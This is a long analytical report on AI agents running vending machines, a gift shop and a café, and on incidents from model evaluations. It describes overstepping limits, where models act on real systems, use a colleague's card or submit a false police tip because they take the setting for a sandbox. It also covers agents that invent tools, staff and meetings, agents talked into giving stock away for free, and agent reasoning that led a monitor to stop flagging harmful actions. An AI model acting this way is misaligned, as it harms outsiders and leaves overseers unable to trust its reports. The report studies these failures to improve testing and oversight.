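Steering changes the activations instead of reading them. Researchers find a pattern that accompanies the thought of being tested, suppress it while the model works, and compare the model's conduct with and without the change. Testers usually worry that a model behaves well because it has noticed the test, in which case its conduct should get worse under suppression. But if the innocent reading of Fable 5 is right, and it skipped payments only because it thought the customers were simulated, suppression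 should make it start paying them. The comparison also needs a control in which researchers suppress an unrelated pattern equally strongly, because any such change can disrupt a model's behaviour.

Finally, the investigators edited the record and let the model continue from there. Just before Mythos 5 committed to its plan, signs that the system was real raised the share of replies mentioning that possibility from about 11% to 88%. The model went ahead about 45% of the time with or without those signs. Only a clear statement that the internet was real stopped it from pursuing the plan by the same route. Its stated belief in a simulation therefore explains rather little of what it did.

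The same experiment on Fable 5 would be strong evidence about why it skipped the payment. If more realistic customers changed what the model wrote about them but not whether it paid, then it was using the simulation as an excuse for not paying.

Anthropic also tried to reproduce the behaviour in artificial environments and ran into the same problem as Vending-Bench. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs, Claude Opus 5 in 31% and Claude Mythos 5.1 in 33%. In the harmful runs, the models correctly described the situation as at least partly fake, which makes it hard to know how the newer models would have behaved in a real system. In about a quarter of its harmful runs, Mythos 5 thought the systems were real but the people in them were bots or actors. A business agent could make a similar mistake by trusting its bank balance but doubting that its customers exist.

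### Real systems that models took for a test

Fable 5 was right about its customers, but Mythos 5 wrongly described real systems as simulated while acting on them. Anthropic suspects that training contributes to this. Much of training takes place in simulated environments, so a model that is unsure may have learned to assume it is in one.

Anthropic found examples of this reasoning during training, including some about money. In one task, Mythos 5 needed to buy a ticket and had access to a colleague's credit card. It noted that using the card without clear permission might be financial misuse, but went ahead, reasoning that it was in a sandbox. In other tasks it guessed card numbers or made up financial details for application forms. The model excused bad behaviour this way in only about 0.025% of episodes, and the websites really were simulated, but an agent that has learned to reason like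 this is still a poor choice to hold a company card.

Claude Opus 4.7, unlike some other models in these incidents, recognised that it had reached a real company's system, but it assumed that the company was part of the exercise. Further signs that the company was real did not change its behaviour. A notice that access was not permitted reduced how often it engaged with the system from about 69% to 23%, and an explicit prohibition from the operator reduced this to zero. A shop agent might similarly identify a supplier correctly as real but be wrong about whether its principal has authorised an order.

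Other tests have affected outsiders without a configuration error. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access for a security exercise. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise's scope that affected real people and organisations.

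Agents have also caused milder problems during ordinary web tasks. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes models that submitted sensitive forms on real websites and worked around restrictions to reach data behind a fee. The company considers the real-world impact minimal. Stan's *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police* (2026) reports that Anthropic's agents also filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a State Department form, none of which the department processed.

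Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip, saying that it might have information about an unsolved murder. Its task was to invent and carry out example tasks on random web pages. The instructions quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) barred the model from logging in, opening accounts, giving out personal data, buying things or sending anything destructive, but did not forbid submitting forms.

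### Live payments and live e-mail

A gap much like the one in Haiku 4.5's instructions can arise when an agent runs a shop. A tester who forbids purchases may be thinking only of card payments, which leaves the agent free to e-mail a wholesaler an order for 20 kilograms of tomatoes. The order itself is the commitment, so a fake payment tool doesn't make a test with a live e-mail account harmless.

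Agents also become less likely to follow written rules over a long run. Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time when the investigators reminded it of the limits of its task immediately before its next step, but only 40% of the time when the reminder came three turns earlier. A business agent may work through thousands of turns after reading its first instructions, so a spending limit at the top of the prompt is weak protection. The scaffold should enforce the limit and refuse to send e-mails to addresses that the tester has not approved. If the tools are live, the tester should also tell the agent plainly that the people and the money are real, and repeat this when it is about to place an order.

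Anthropic has turned off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it has confirmed that its monitoring works. This protects outsiders, but a model can more easily recognise an isolated test and may then behave differently. Anthropic's office shop avoided some of this difficulty because the agent had real customers, but its e-mails could reach only Andon Labs, so it could not send an order to a stranger.

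When a test uses live tools, somebody has to promptly check what the agent sends, or a wholesaler could deliver the tomatoes before anyone notices the order. Haiku 4.5 submitted its tip on July 18, and the police told reporters that they knew nothing about it until Anthropic contacted them in October, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

The check should focus on the agent's actions, because its explanations can mislead a reviewer. One of Anthropic's automatic monitors flagged about half of Mythos 5's actions without access to the model's reasoning, but only about 1% with it, because the reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. A shop owner who approves orders based on the agent's own summaries could be misled in the same way.

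## Office shops run by an agent, 2025 and after

Andon Labs built the first version of Project Vend in about three days. The founders told Latent Space that they reused almost all the code from the original Vending-Bench and replaced the simulated parts. In spring 2025 they put the agent in charge of a small fridge in Anthropic's San Francisco lunchroom. They had ruled out a public site because they expected vandalism. Because most of the software was the same, the shop gave an early look at what changes when real customers replace a sales formula.

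### A month in the lunchroom

The shop was the fridge, some baskets on top and an iPad for self-checkout. Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran it for about a month under the nickname Claudius. Anthropic told the agent to make a profit and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. It could search the web, keep notes, change prices and chat with customers on Slack, the company's messaging service. It couldn't touch the fridge, so people from Andon Labs restocked and inspected it for an hourly fee.

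People also limited the agent's control over its money. Its bank balance was an entry in Andon Labs' database. Backlund said in *Autonomous Organizations*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, that his team checked every big purchase. They let most of them through but would have stopped something like a $6,000 titanium cube. The shop's losses therefore don't show how much the agent would have lost without these checks.

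The shop started with $1,000. AI Weirdness' *When a chatbot runs your store* describes Anthropic's chart of its net worth, which fell steadily, levelled off, rose slowly from about $850 to $900 and then dropped suddenly to about $750. TIME puts the final figure at just under $800. The sudden drop came from tungsten cubes, which are small, very heavy metal blocks. An employee jokingly asked for one, and colleagues joined in. The agent ordered about 40 and sold most of them at a loss because it quoted prices without looking up what the cubes cost. Lewis-Kraus's New Yorker report, *What Is Claude?*, says that cube sales on a single day in April cut the shop's net worth by 17%. This fits the fall from $900 to $750, so the cube sales caused more than half of the month's loss.

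Some of the agent's mistakes hardly show in the shop's net worth because they only meant a missed profit. A customer offered $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, and the agent replied that it would keep the request in mind. The $85 it passed up would have covered more than a third of the month's loss. The agent also kept charging $3 for Coke Zero after a customer pointed out that the staff fridge next to the shop had the same drink for free.

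The agent gave discounts to nearly everyone. It offered Anthropic employees 25% off, and one of them asked whether this made sense when 99% of its customers were Anthropic employees. The agent conceded the point and announced that it would abolish discount codes, but it was handing them out again within days. According to Lewis-Kraus, employees also made up their own codes, and one of them got 100% off.

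For a time, the agent told customers to pay into an account it had invented on the payment app Venmo. In the simulation this mistake would have cost nothing, because software handled every sale regardless of what the agent wrote. A real customer may follow the instruction and send money to a stranger.

On March 31, the agent referred to a conversation with Sarah, a nonexistent Andon Labs employee. When a real employee corrected it, the agent threatened to find another restocking service. It also claimed to have signed its contract with the company in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the cartoon family's address in *The Simpsons*. The next morning it promised to deliver orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When employees objected that a language model can't wear clothes, it sent alarmed e-mails to Anthropic's security team. It then recorded a meeting with that team that never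 took place, in which it had supposedly learned that its belief in being human was an April Fool's joke. After giving employees this explanation, it went back to work.

Anthropic does not know what set this off. On The Cognitive Revolution, Petersson traced it to an argument between the agent and Backlund, whose short, casual messages the agent considered unprofessional. He said the idea that it was human then spread into the chats it was having with customers at the same time. The simulation had no customer chats, but it had given some warning of this kind of breakdown. The agent that wrote to the FBI, which ran on a closely related model, had also built a story on something that never happened.

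### New models, new procedures and a chief executive

By December 2025, when Anthropic described the second phase of the project, the shop had a second machine in San Francisco and branches in New York and London. Newer models ran it, first Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. The agent now had a system for tracking customers, suppliers and orders, and always saw what it had paid for each item. It could compare prices in a web browser and collect a customer's money before ordering. It still could not pay for anything itself, so it had to go through a person for every purchase.

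Two more agents joined the shopkeeper. Clothius designed and ordered T-shirts, stress balls and other merchandise. Seymour Cash acted as chief executive, set sales targets and ruled on requests for discounts. Andon Labs also split the shopkeeper into parallel branches, because a single agent had to switch between ten conversations and handled them all badly.

The shop made heavy weekly losses in April and May but steady weekly profits from October, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence*. It earned a margin of more than 40% on stress balls but sold hats with its own name on them at a 50% loss.

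Anthropic gives much of the credit to making the agent check a product's price and delivery time with its research tools before answering a request. Prices went up and customers waited longer, but the quotes became realistic. Anthropic also credits better prompts and the clear division of work between Clothius and the shopkeeper.

The chief executive agent, Seymour Cash, gets little credit. After it arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items halved. But it approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them, and since it refused more than a hundred, it must have approved roughly 800 or more. It also tripled refunds and doubled store credits, which cost the shop money. Both agents ran on the same model, and Backlund told Latent Space that they usually persuaded each other. The shopkeeper would describe a customer's difficult situation,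 and the chief executive would agree to an exception. Some nights they exchanged messages until morning, by which time they were writing about "eternal transcendence".

These records can't show how much of the improvement came from the newer models and how much from the scaffold, because Anthropic changed both in overlapping steps and says there was no clean break between the phases. Customers were also getting tired of pressing for discounts, the range had shifted towards merchandise, and tungsten cubes became easier to sell at a profit after Andon Labs bought a laser engraver.

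To separate the effect of the model from that of the scaffold, a tester would need to run both the old and new models with each scaffold, old and new. In an invented example, the old model with the old scaffold loses $50 a week, changing either one alone brings the shop to zero, and changing both brings a profit of $100. The new model then adds $50 a week with the old scaffold and $100 with the new one, so its contribution depends on the scaffold. Project Vend compared only the old model and scaffold with the new model and scaffold, and did so at different times of the year. A simulation could test all four combinations for a few thousand dollars, but it would lack the real customers who caused most of the trouble.

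### The newsroom machine

By autumn, Anthropic's staff had largely stopped trying to fool the agent, and the company looked for people who would. In mid-November it offered a machine to the Wall Street Journal, where the columnist Joanna Stern looked after it for three weeks. According to her article, *We Let AI Run Our Office Vending Machine* (2025), the machine had no sensors or locks, so she stocked it and logged its contents herself. The agent started with $1,000. Its first version used Sonnet 3.7 and needed a person's approval for each purchase. After a week, Anthropic replaced it with a version that used Sonnet 4.5, reported to Seymour Cash and could place orders of up to $80 by itself.

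The first version of the agent was strict while only a handful of colleagues were in the Slack channel, and it refused to order a PlayStation. Then Stern let in nearly 70 journalists. One of them, Katherine Long, spent hours and more than 140 messages persuading the agent that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, until it announced two hours of free goods. Another journalist told the agent it was breaking a company rule, which he had invented, and demanded that it stop charging, so it set every price to zero. Around the same time it bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish and gave them all away, by which point it was more than $1,000 in the red.

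This sum reflects human decisions as well as the agent's judgment. Stern approved purchases in the first version, so she presumably approved the PlayStation, and a reviewer who is enjoying the experiment is a weak safeguard. The newspaper later returned the console, which reduced the loss the agent had run up.

The second version held out for a while. Long then posted forged minutes of a board meeting that suspended the authority of Seymour Cash, the chief executive, and ended all sales for profit. The shopkeeper recognised the minutes as a probable fraud and warned Seymour Cash, which demanded that a board member confirm them. After discussing it with the shopkeeper, Seymour Cash accepted the board's decision anyway, and everything was free again. A rule in the scaffold preventing chat messages from setting prices to zero would probably have stopped this, whereas better fraud detection would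 not have, because the agents had already spotted the forgery.

Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that the agent's context window had filled up and that it had lost track of its goals. Backlund had noticed something similar in Anthropic's office. He told The Cognitive Revolution that tricks of one or two messages usually failed there, while a story built up over ten or more messages always worked. But long persuasion also fills the window, so either the persuasion or the full window could explain these cases. A tester could separate the two explanations by filling the window with an equally long harmless chat before making the same demand. If the agent refused, the persuasion must have been the cause.

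The newsroom result may also not apply to the Claude models that the public uses. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team behind the experiment, told Stern that the agent's model had fewer guardrails.

### Seven machines and six models

The Wall Street Journal's machine was a single shop with unusually determined users. Andon Labs' *Safety Report* (August 2025) covers seven machines in the offices of AI companies and related firms. More than 500 people used them, and sales totaled just over $14,000, or about $2,000 per machine. The agents ran on six models. None of the agents made a meaningful profit, even though Andon Labs regularly stepped in to help.

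The biggest mistakes caused mostly nominal losses. An agent using Claude Sonnet 4 announced a happy hour in which $1 bought $50 of store credit. A customer asked for $50,000 of credit for $1,000, and the agent then let him pay the $1,000 out of the credit. It also agreed to sell a Tesla Cybertruck for $1. Andon Labs describes the credit as a direct loss of $49,000, but a snack machine could never have delivered goods worth that much. After someone questioned the happy hour's finances, the agent asked Andon Labs for guidance and eventually cancelled the orders.

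Several agents made things up. One running on GPT-5 falsely said it had a tool for filling Amazon shopping carts and, when Backlund challenged it, supplied a name and a list of settings for the tool. Another, running on OpenAI's smaller model gpt-oss-20b, invented a pricing team and, when Petersson asked who was on it, made up four names. In nearly all the deception that Andon Labs found in the office shops, the agent fabricated something to satisfy the person it was talking to. The lies that Andon Labs later found in Vending-Bench 2 and the Arena mostly helped the agent make or keep money. The newer models may be more focused on profit, but the simulated customers also gave them far less chance to lie out of eagerness to please.

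People caught some errors before they did damage. One agent drafted an e-mail to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to license language-processing algorithms for a customer who claimed to have $1 million, but a reviewer stopped it. Elsewhere, pranksters copied the Slack profile of an Andon Labs employee and talked the agent into selling MacBooks for $5 each. The order never went out because a person had to confirm the final purchase. The scaffold was at fault because it showed the agent only senders' names, so even a far more capable model would have struggled to tell the pranksters from the employee.

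### Customers who talk

Backlund considers chatting with customers by far the biggest difference between the office shops and the early 2025 version of Vending-Bench, in which customers never spoke. He and Petersson had expected the agent to study sales figures and try out new snacks. They had not designed the shop for special orders, but customers placed them, and most of what the founders learned came from those orders.

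Many customers helped the agent. An employee suggested taking advance orders for unusual items, and it started a service for them. Others warned it about the pointless discount and the free Coke Zero, and colleagues stopped the phase-two agents from agreeing to an illegal futures contract and from offering a wage below the legal minimum. Andon Labs found that its own staff or a well-meaning customer could keep an agent on course by reminding it about profit. Such help makes the accounts look better than they would if the agent had worked alone, and a log of only the operators' interventions would leave it out.

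Customers also influenced each other, as they did with the tungsten cubes. The simulation's sales formula can't represent one customer's joke leading to dozens of orders for something the shop has never stocked. An agent that plans from past sales would fail to predict both the start of such a fad and its end, when everyone who wants a cube has one.

News of a successful trick spread in the same way. Kevin Troy, who worked on the project at Anthropic, told TIME that the agent often gave in to appeals to fairness. A customer would complain that a colleague had a discount code and he did not. Customers thus used one discount to argue for another, so the true cost of a discount included the later ones it led to. The 500 users in the safety report are also not 500 independent tests of the agents, because once one person in an office finds a phrase that works, many others may repeat it.

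Anthropic employees pushed the shopkeeper agent into errors when it held a vote on a name for the new chief executive. One employee told it that all 164,000 Apple employees supported his suggestion, and it counted their votes. Another convinced it that the vote was about who should hold the job, and it declared him chief executive. The project's overseers had to take back control.

### Are these customers too unusual?

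Petersson himself has raised the main objection to this evidence. He told The Cognitive Revolution that the machines in AI companies were probably less realistic than the simulation, because the researchers there treated the agent as a mascot and competed to outwit it. An employee who forged a discount code also lost neither money nor access to the shop, and nobody would have reported them to the police. Andon Labs reports that people at every site try to trick the agents several times on most days, and concedes that this may make the tests less realistic.

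Backlund replied that people will try to mess with any agent they can chat with, wherever it is. Petersson accepted this but thought the simulation would still be the better guide if nobody knew an agent was running the machine.

Both can be right because they concern different shops. Customers cannot argue with a machine that only takes payments, so a sales formula may describe their behavior well enough. An owner who chose such a machine would avoid most of the trouble but lose the special orders that made the office shops popular.

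For a shop with a chat channel, the expected loss from manipulation is the number of attempts, times the chance that an attempt succeeds, times the average loss per success. The office records almost certainly overstate how many attempts an ordinary shop would face. They are better evidence of the success rate, since a forged document looks the same whoever sends it. The loss per success was artificially low because operators blocked large purchases and cancelled absurd orders.

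The public would be less persistent than the office customers were, but a low rate of attempts would not protect a public shop very much. In the newsroom, two people made everything free for about 70 people. Strangers do face a risk that employees don't, since posing as a member of staff to get a cheap laptop is fraud. But a stranger who succeeds keeps the laptop and tells nobody, whereas the journalists returned the PlayStation and published their methods.

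Newer agents seem harder to fool. Before a conference in June 2026, about 25 Fortune journalists tried to make an Andon Labs agent called Vendo misbehave while it was buying supplies for the event. According to *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026), Vendo refused to buy firearms and marijuana and rejected a forged letter on hotel stationery. The test was short and did not include weeks of persuasion, so it is only modest evidence of progress.

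Vendo did worse with ordinary requests. When dozens arrived at once, it lost track of several orders, recorded items as bought when it had not bought them, and then ordered everything the night before the conference. The supplies arrived just in time. The Anthropic shop, which by 2026 was profitable and could buy from Amazon itself, had a similar problem that customers did not cause. Backlund told Latent Space that Seymour Cash once ordered the shopkeeper to let Seymour Cash handle a purchase. The shopkeeper had already started the checkout and read the message only after it had paid.

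## A store and a café run by agents for months

In April 2026, Andon Labs opened a store in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm and put an agent in charge of each. Both are open to the public, and unlike the office vending machines, they pay rent and employ staff. Both were still losing money in mid-September, according to *Andon Labs が Pion を公開した理由* (technews, 2026), a Japanese summary of a post by the company. Andon Labs attributes the losses to high rent and staff costs, and expects better models to make a profit eventually.

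### A gift shop with $100,000

Andon Labs signed a three-year lease on a shop at Union and Webster streets and gave its agent, Luna, a corporate credit card. According to SFist's *New Boutique in SF's Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026), Luna had to spend less than $100,000 and make a profit, though the founders did not expect the store to earn much. Luna ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 at first. PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI* reports that Luna decided what kind of store to open, chose the goods and prices, and commissioned a muralist to paint the logo.

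The result was an odd gift shop. A New York Times article from the opening weeks, reprinted as The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026), mentions empty front windows, no price tags, four copies of a book about mushrooms and many candles. Customers pick up a telephone and tell Luna what they want to buy. When a reporter from the local news site SFGate asked for an Olipop, a brand of soda, Luna replied that the store didn't sell lollipops. The clerk at the counter was not allowed to sell him the soda.

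Petersson showed the store's dashboard in his 2026 talk. Between March 4 and June 22, the store made 512 sales worth $17,194, and running the models cost $15,744. The bank balance fell from about $100,000 to $66,612.

An average sale therefore brought in $33.58, while the models cost $30.75 per sale. That left $2.83 for the goods, the clerks and the rent. These figures slightly overstate the model cost per sale, because the dashboard starts about five weeks before the store opened, when Luna was already working but had nothing to sell. Still, the models cost far more than in a simulation. A simulated year of Vending-Bench 2 costs about $810 even with GPT-6 Astra. A live store gives an agent much more to handle, including phone calls, messages from staff and photographs of the shop floor.

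The store also had few customers. If it opened around April 10, it made about 48 sales a week, or less than one an hour over the 56 weekly opening hours listed on Andon Market's website. Luna could have chosen better goods, but at that rate no selection would have covered the cost of the location.

### The store after June

In September, the SFGate reporter found no other customers in the store on a sunny weekday afternoon. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) quotes his article at length, along with an IEEE Spectrum interview with Felix Carson, the clerk. When Carson gave the interview, two people had come in during the first hour of his shift. Both took free pins and stickers and bought nothing.

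According to the SFGate article, the store had $60,000 left, only about $6,600 less than in June, and its revenue lagged far behind the cost of the models. These two claims are hard to reconcile if the account pays for everything. In June, total revenue was still $1,450 higher than the model bill. For revenue to be far behind by September, model fees over the summer must have exceeded the summer's revenue by several thousand dollars. That shortfall alone would explain most of the $6,600 and leave almost nothing for three months of rent, wages and stock.

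Andon Labs may therefore pay some of the store's costs from another account, or it may have added money to this one. If model fees are among the costs paid elsewhere, the store had used up about $49,000 by June 22, rather than $33,000. To judge whether an agent could run a shop like this, an owner would need to see rent, wages, stock and model fees listed separately.

The most recent figure is an unlabelled $26,247.21 on the store's iPad, shown in a photograph published with KQED's *When Your Boss Is AI (And Can Fire You)* (2026) on December 2. The iPad also shows the name of a newer model, Claude Fable 5.2. If the figure is the bank balance, the store has lost about $34,000 since September, a much faster loss than over the summer. If it is total revenue, the store has taken in about $9,000 since June 22, or less than $400 a week, compared with about $1,600 a week in the spring. The figure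 could also be something else.

By the time of the talk, Luna had moved from Sonnet 4.6 to Claude Opus 4.7 and then to Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 had scored well below Opus 4.7 in Vending-Bench 2. It is hard to tell from the store whether the same happens with real customers, because the two models ran it at different times and the number of customers was probably changing for other reasons. Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, posted in Luna's name thirteen days after the store opened, acknowledged that some people came only out of curiosity about the AI and that this would not sustain a three-year lease.

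### The café's first two months

Mona, the agent at Andon Café, ran on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and had a budget of a little over $21,000. Its instructions were to run the café profitably, be friendly, work out the details by itself and ask for new tools if it needed them. It arranged electricity, internet and permits, and opened accounts with wholesalers.

Early reports about the café's finances drew opposite conclusions. PYMNTS reported in a headline that business had boomed. In May, Landymore (2026) wrote in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* that the agent was driving the café out of business. He cited $5,700 in sales against more than $16,000 spent from its budget, and blamed needless supplies. But according to Daily Sabah, much of the cash had gone on one-time setup costs.

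A later figure from Andon Labs supports the second explanation. By early June, the café had spent about $15,000 with suppliers and taken in about $9,000, a loss of roughly $6,000 before fixed costs such as rent. Even if all of this loss had occurred by May, it would account for well under half of the missing $16,000. The result was still poor, since the agent paid suppliers about $1.67 for every dollar that customers spent.

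Some of the supplies Mona bought were useless. It ordered 120 eggs, although the café has no stove. When the baristas said they couldn't cook them, Mona suggested using the high-speed oven, until they pointed out that the eggs would probably explode. It also bought 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes, 6,000 napkins, 3,000 nitrile gloves, nine litres of coconut milk and four first-aid kits.

Mona's strangest orders, which were also the most reported, may have cost the café less than the routine mistakes. Napkins and gloves keep, so the café will use them eventually. At ten customers a day and one napkin each, 6,000 napkins would last 600 days. Bread is cheaper to buy but worthless by the next day, and Mona often ordered far too much of it. Andon Labs has not broken the $15,000 down by product, so these losses can't be compared directly.

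The effects of ordering too little bread are harder to see because sales records don't show missed sales. When Mona missed a bakery's deadline, the baristas took sandwiches off the menu, and that day's records would show only that none were sold. An agent that plans from past sales could conclude that demand for sandwiches is low and order even less bread. To avoid this, the records also need to show when a product was unavailable.

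Customers could also take advantage of Mona. One e-mailed saying they had been given a 99% discount and asked how to use it. Mona congratulated them and explained that a barista could enter it at the till. The barista could still have refused, so Mona's mistake did not automatically cost the café money, but the agent at the Wall Street Journal's machine could set every price to zero by itself.

### Would a better memory have helped?

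Hanna Petersson, a member of Andon Labs' technical staff, told the Associated Press that Mona probably had ordering problems because old orders drop out of its limited context window.

A human manager who forgot having ordered napkins would still see the boxes in the storeroom. Mona has that information only if somebody has counted the stock and the agent looks up the count.

Forgetting could explain why Mona bought the same thing twice, and perhaps why it missed a daily deadline it had met before. It does not explain the eggs, which Mona could have avoided buying by checking whether the kitchen could cook them. It also does not explain the canned tomatoes, because Mona remembered that fresh ones had been spoiling and chose a bad solution. The napkins could be a result of poor judgment or of forgetting, depending on whether Mona bought all 6,000 at once or in several orders.

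Andon Labs could test the explanation with the café's existing logs by checking whether the earlier order was still in the agent's context window at each repeated purchase. If it had dropped out in most cases, memory is the likely cause. If many repeats happened while it was still in view, a larger window would not help much. There is some reason to expect the second result, because failures in the original Vending-Bench had no clear link to full context windows.

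### From Gemini to GPT-5.5

Around the beginning of June, Andon Labs replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Lukas Petersson said the 99% discount was part of the reason. The café's profit before fixed costs then improved modestly. Petersson thought that GPT-5.5 seemed better at the job but that the situation was too messy to be sure.

His main concern was publicity. Newspapers wrote about the café when it opened, and the attention affected Gemini's results but not GPT-5.5's. This could bias the comparison in either direction. Curious visitors buy coffee, which raises Gemini's sales. But they also make demand hard to predict, so the agent orders too much bread one day and too little the next, and some visitors come to trick it. Nobody knows which effect was larger, so the comparison can't be corrected by adding or subtracting a fixed amount.

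GPT-5.5 also took over a café that was already full of supplies. Most of the loss under Gemini seems to have come early, with a steep drop in mid-April, when the café opened. If the café uses $50 worth of napkins, gloves and similar goods a week, and Gemini had bought enough for several months, GPT-5.5 would look $50 a week better even if its decisions were no better. This advantage would be easier to remove than the effect of publicity. Andon Labs could count the stock on the day of the change and charge each model for the supplies the café used, not the supplies the model bought.

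The agent's individual decisions are more informative than the profit figures. GPT-5.5 was much harder to manipulate, but sometimes too strict. It refused an influencer's offer to advertise the café to 17,000 followers in return for something free. Petersson thought the offer was worth accepting, and he may be right, since the café would have risked little, but it isn't known how many of those followers live in Stockholm.

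When Andon Labs asked GPT-5.5 to justify the café's opening hours, it checked the sales records, found that nobody had bought anything before opening or after closing time, and defended the existing schedule on that basis. But the café had never been open at other times, so the records could not have shown any such purchases. This is the same mistake as with the missing sandwiches. The agent could have tested the hours by opening an hour earlier for two weeks and comparing the extra sales with the extra wages.

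### Who makes the decisions

Lichtenberg reports that Petersson told Fortune agents were running real businesses "without a single human decision-maker". Good Morning America's *This San Francisco shop is run completely by an AI agent* (2026) describes the founders as free to sit back and observe. Petersson said in his talk that "we don't touch" the café.

The SFGate reporter came to the opposite conclusion about the store, writing that Luna still needed people to rubber-stamp any decision it made. In its post, Luna claimed to make dozens of decisions a day on orders, prices, schedules and advertising, mostly without human input. It said that in one week it had approved orders for tinned seafood and greeting cards and agreed consignment deals with artists without prior approval. It said it took broken tools, missing capabilities and strategic uncertainties to its "Board", apparently the people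 at Andon Labs who oversee it.

The post is weak evidence because a language model's description of its own work can be wrong. The agent that ran a shop in Anthropic's office, for example, once recorded a meeting that never took place. Luna wrote the post in reply to a Hacker News reader who had asked for logs separating human decisions from the agent's. Luna gave a description and a few examples instead, which cannot show how often the Board intervened.

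The table lists what is known about the division of work at the two businesses. Its row on the dismissal is based on *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey, 2026).

| Matter | Agent | People |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Premises and budget | Designed and stocked the store | Andon Labs signed both leases and provided the money |
| Orders and prices | Chose goods, suppliers and prices | Staff told Mona when goods were unusable |
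| Serving customers | Took store orders by telephone | Clerks greeted customers and filled shelves; baristas made the coffee and worked the till |
| Broken checkout tool at the store | Reported it to the Board | The Board had to deal with it, because Luna could not |
| Dismissal at the store | Recommended it | Reviewed it and carried it out |
| Choice of model | None | Andon Labs replaced the model at both businesses |

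So Petersson's claim is roughly right about daily purchasing but wrong about the business as a whole. The agents do seem to have made most of the bad orders themselves. But Andon Labs chose the location, which is one of the most important decisions in retail. Petersson pointed out that the largest drop in the store's balance was a rent payment and had nothing to do with the model's performance. That is fair, but it also means that a human decision caused a good part of the loss. Changing the café's model was another human decision, comparable to a board replacing its chief executive.

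Andon Market's website calls Luna the store's owner, which goes further than Petersson does. But Luna did not sign the lease, and its post lists inventing an account on a forum like Hacker News among the things it can't do, even with permission.

The staff also make decisions that no approval process would record. Luna repeatedly mistakes an electrical cover in photographs of the floor for a loose coaster and asks Carson to remove it, but he ignores the request. He sometimes ignores requests to check something in the back room, because he would have to leave the shop floor unattended. He told IEEE Spectrum that it was almost as if he were running the store and the AI had a checklist, though he also called Luna a "decent manager". The store's results depend partly on his judgment, which prevents small errors from having consequences.

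A useful log would therefore have to cover every request from the agent, not only those where the Board intervened. It could record whether the Board or the staff carried out, changed or ignored each request, and why. If the Board approved 98 of 100 purchases without changes, "rubber stamp" would be a fair description, and the agent would deserve most of the credit or blame for the stock. If the Board changed 30 of them, the accounts would be much weaker evidence of what the agent could do alone.

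### People who never agreed to take part

The clerks and baristas know that they work for an agent, and many of the café's customers come because an agent runs it. Suppliers and officials, however, had no choice about dealing with one, which is why Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, considers such experiments unethical.

Willison gives two examples: a permit application and the "EMERGENCY" e-mails to suppliers. Mona applied to the Stockholm police for an outdoor seating permit and attached a sketch it had generated without ever having seen the street. The police sent it back for revision. Willison compares the café with AI Village, an earlier experiment whose agents infuriated the programmer Rob Pike by sending him unsolicited messages of gratitude. He considers the café worse because suppliers and police officers have to act on the messages they receive, while Pike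 only had to delete his.

Backlund told ABC News that Andon Labs runs the businesses to understand how models behave in situations that it expects to become common. Hanna Petersson said that the café would show which ethical questions arise when an AI employs people and runs a business. PYMNTS reports that the company aims to find the ways agents fail before others use them without oversight. The company also wants to know when an AI could acquire money and other resources by itself, since a badly aligned one might use them for its own purposes. Lukas Petersson justifies testing outside simulations by arguing that models behave differently when they recognise that they are in one.

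These are good reasons to run a live test, but they do not show that suppliers and officials should have to deal with the agent's mistakes. Andon Labs has said that the café is a controlled experiment, not a commercial venture, and people usually expect to be asked before they become part of an experiment. Human café owners also send bad sketches to the police and cancel orders in a panic, and suppliers, who deal with such customers all the time, can charge them a fee or stop selling to them. That is a reasonably good reply to Willison when the café is an ordinary business, but a weaker one when it is an experiment.

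The officials have a stronger complaint than the wholesalers, because a wholesaler earns money from the café and can drop a customer who causes too much trouble, while the police have to process every application. Andon Labs also planned for the agent to deal with officials. Lukas Petersson, in *Andon Labs deploys AI agent to autonomously run a café in Stockholm*, wrote that the company wanted to move the experiment east and "add European bureaucracy". When Mona wrote to the alcohol licensing department, it used the names of Andon Labs employees, so the officials could not know that they were dealing with an agent.

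On the other hand, the known harm is small. One returned sketch and some unnecessary e-mails might have taken up a few hours of other people's time, and reports about these mistakes may help other firms avoid them. If many businesses use agents anyway, the tests will probably reduce the number of such e-mails suppliers receive. But nobody has published a count of the messages or asked the suppliers how long they spent on them, so neither side can show how the harm compares with the benefits.

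More such businesses may soon open. In September 2026, Andon Labs opened a waiting list for people who want agents to run their companies on Pion, the platform it uses for its own businesses. It acknowledges that large numbers of unattended businesses could cause more accidents and argues that strong automatic monitoring has to come first. Andon Labs also has commercial reasons to continue running these businesses. Sources' *What happens when AI runs a store* describes safety evaluations for the leading AI labs as its main business, and a public café is good advertising for a company that tests agents. Its stated reasons may still be sincere, but its commercial interest is a reason not to let Andon Labs alone decide how much other people's time matters.

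Willison wants humans to review agents' outbound actions. Reviewers could preserve the evidence by saving each message exactly as the agent wrote it and noting any mistake before blocking or correcting the message. Andon Labs would still learn that Mona draws streets it has never seen, but the police would not receive the drawing. The company would miss only the recipient's reaction and what the agent did next.

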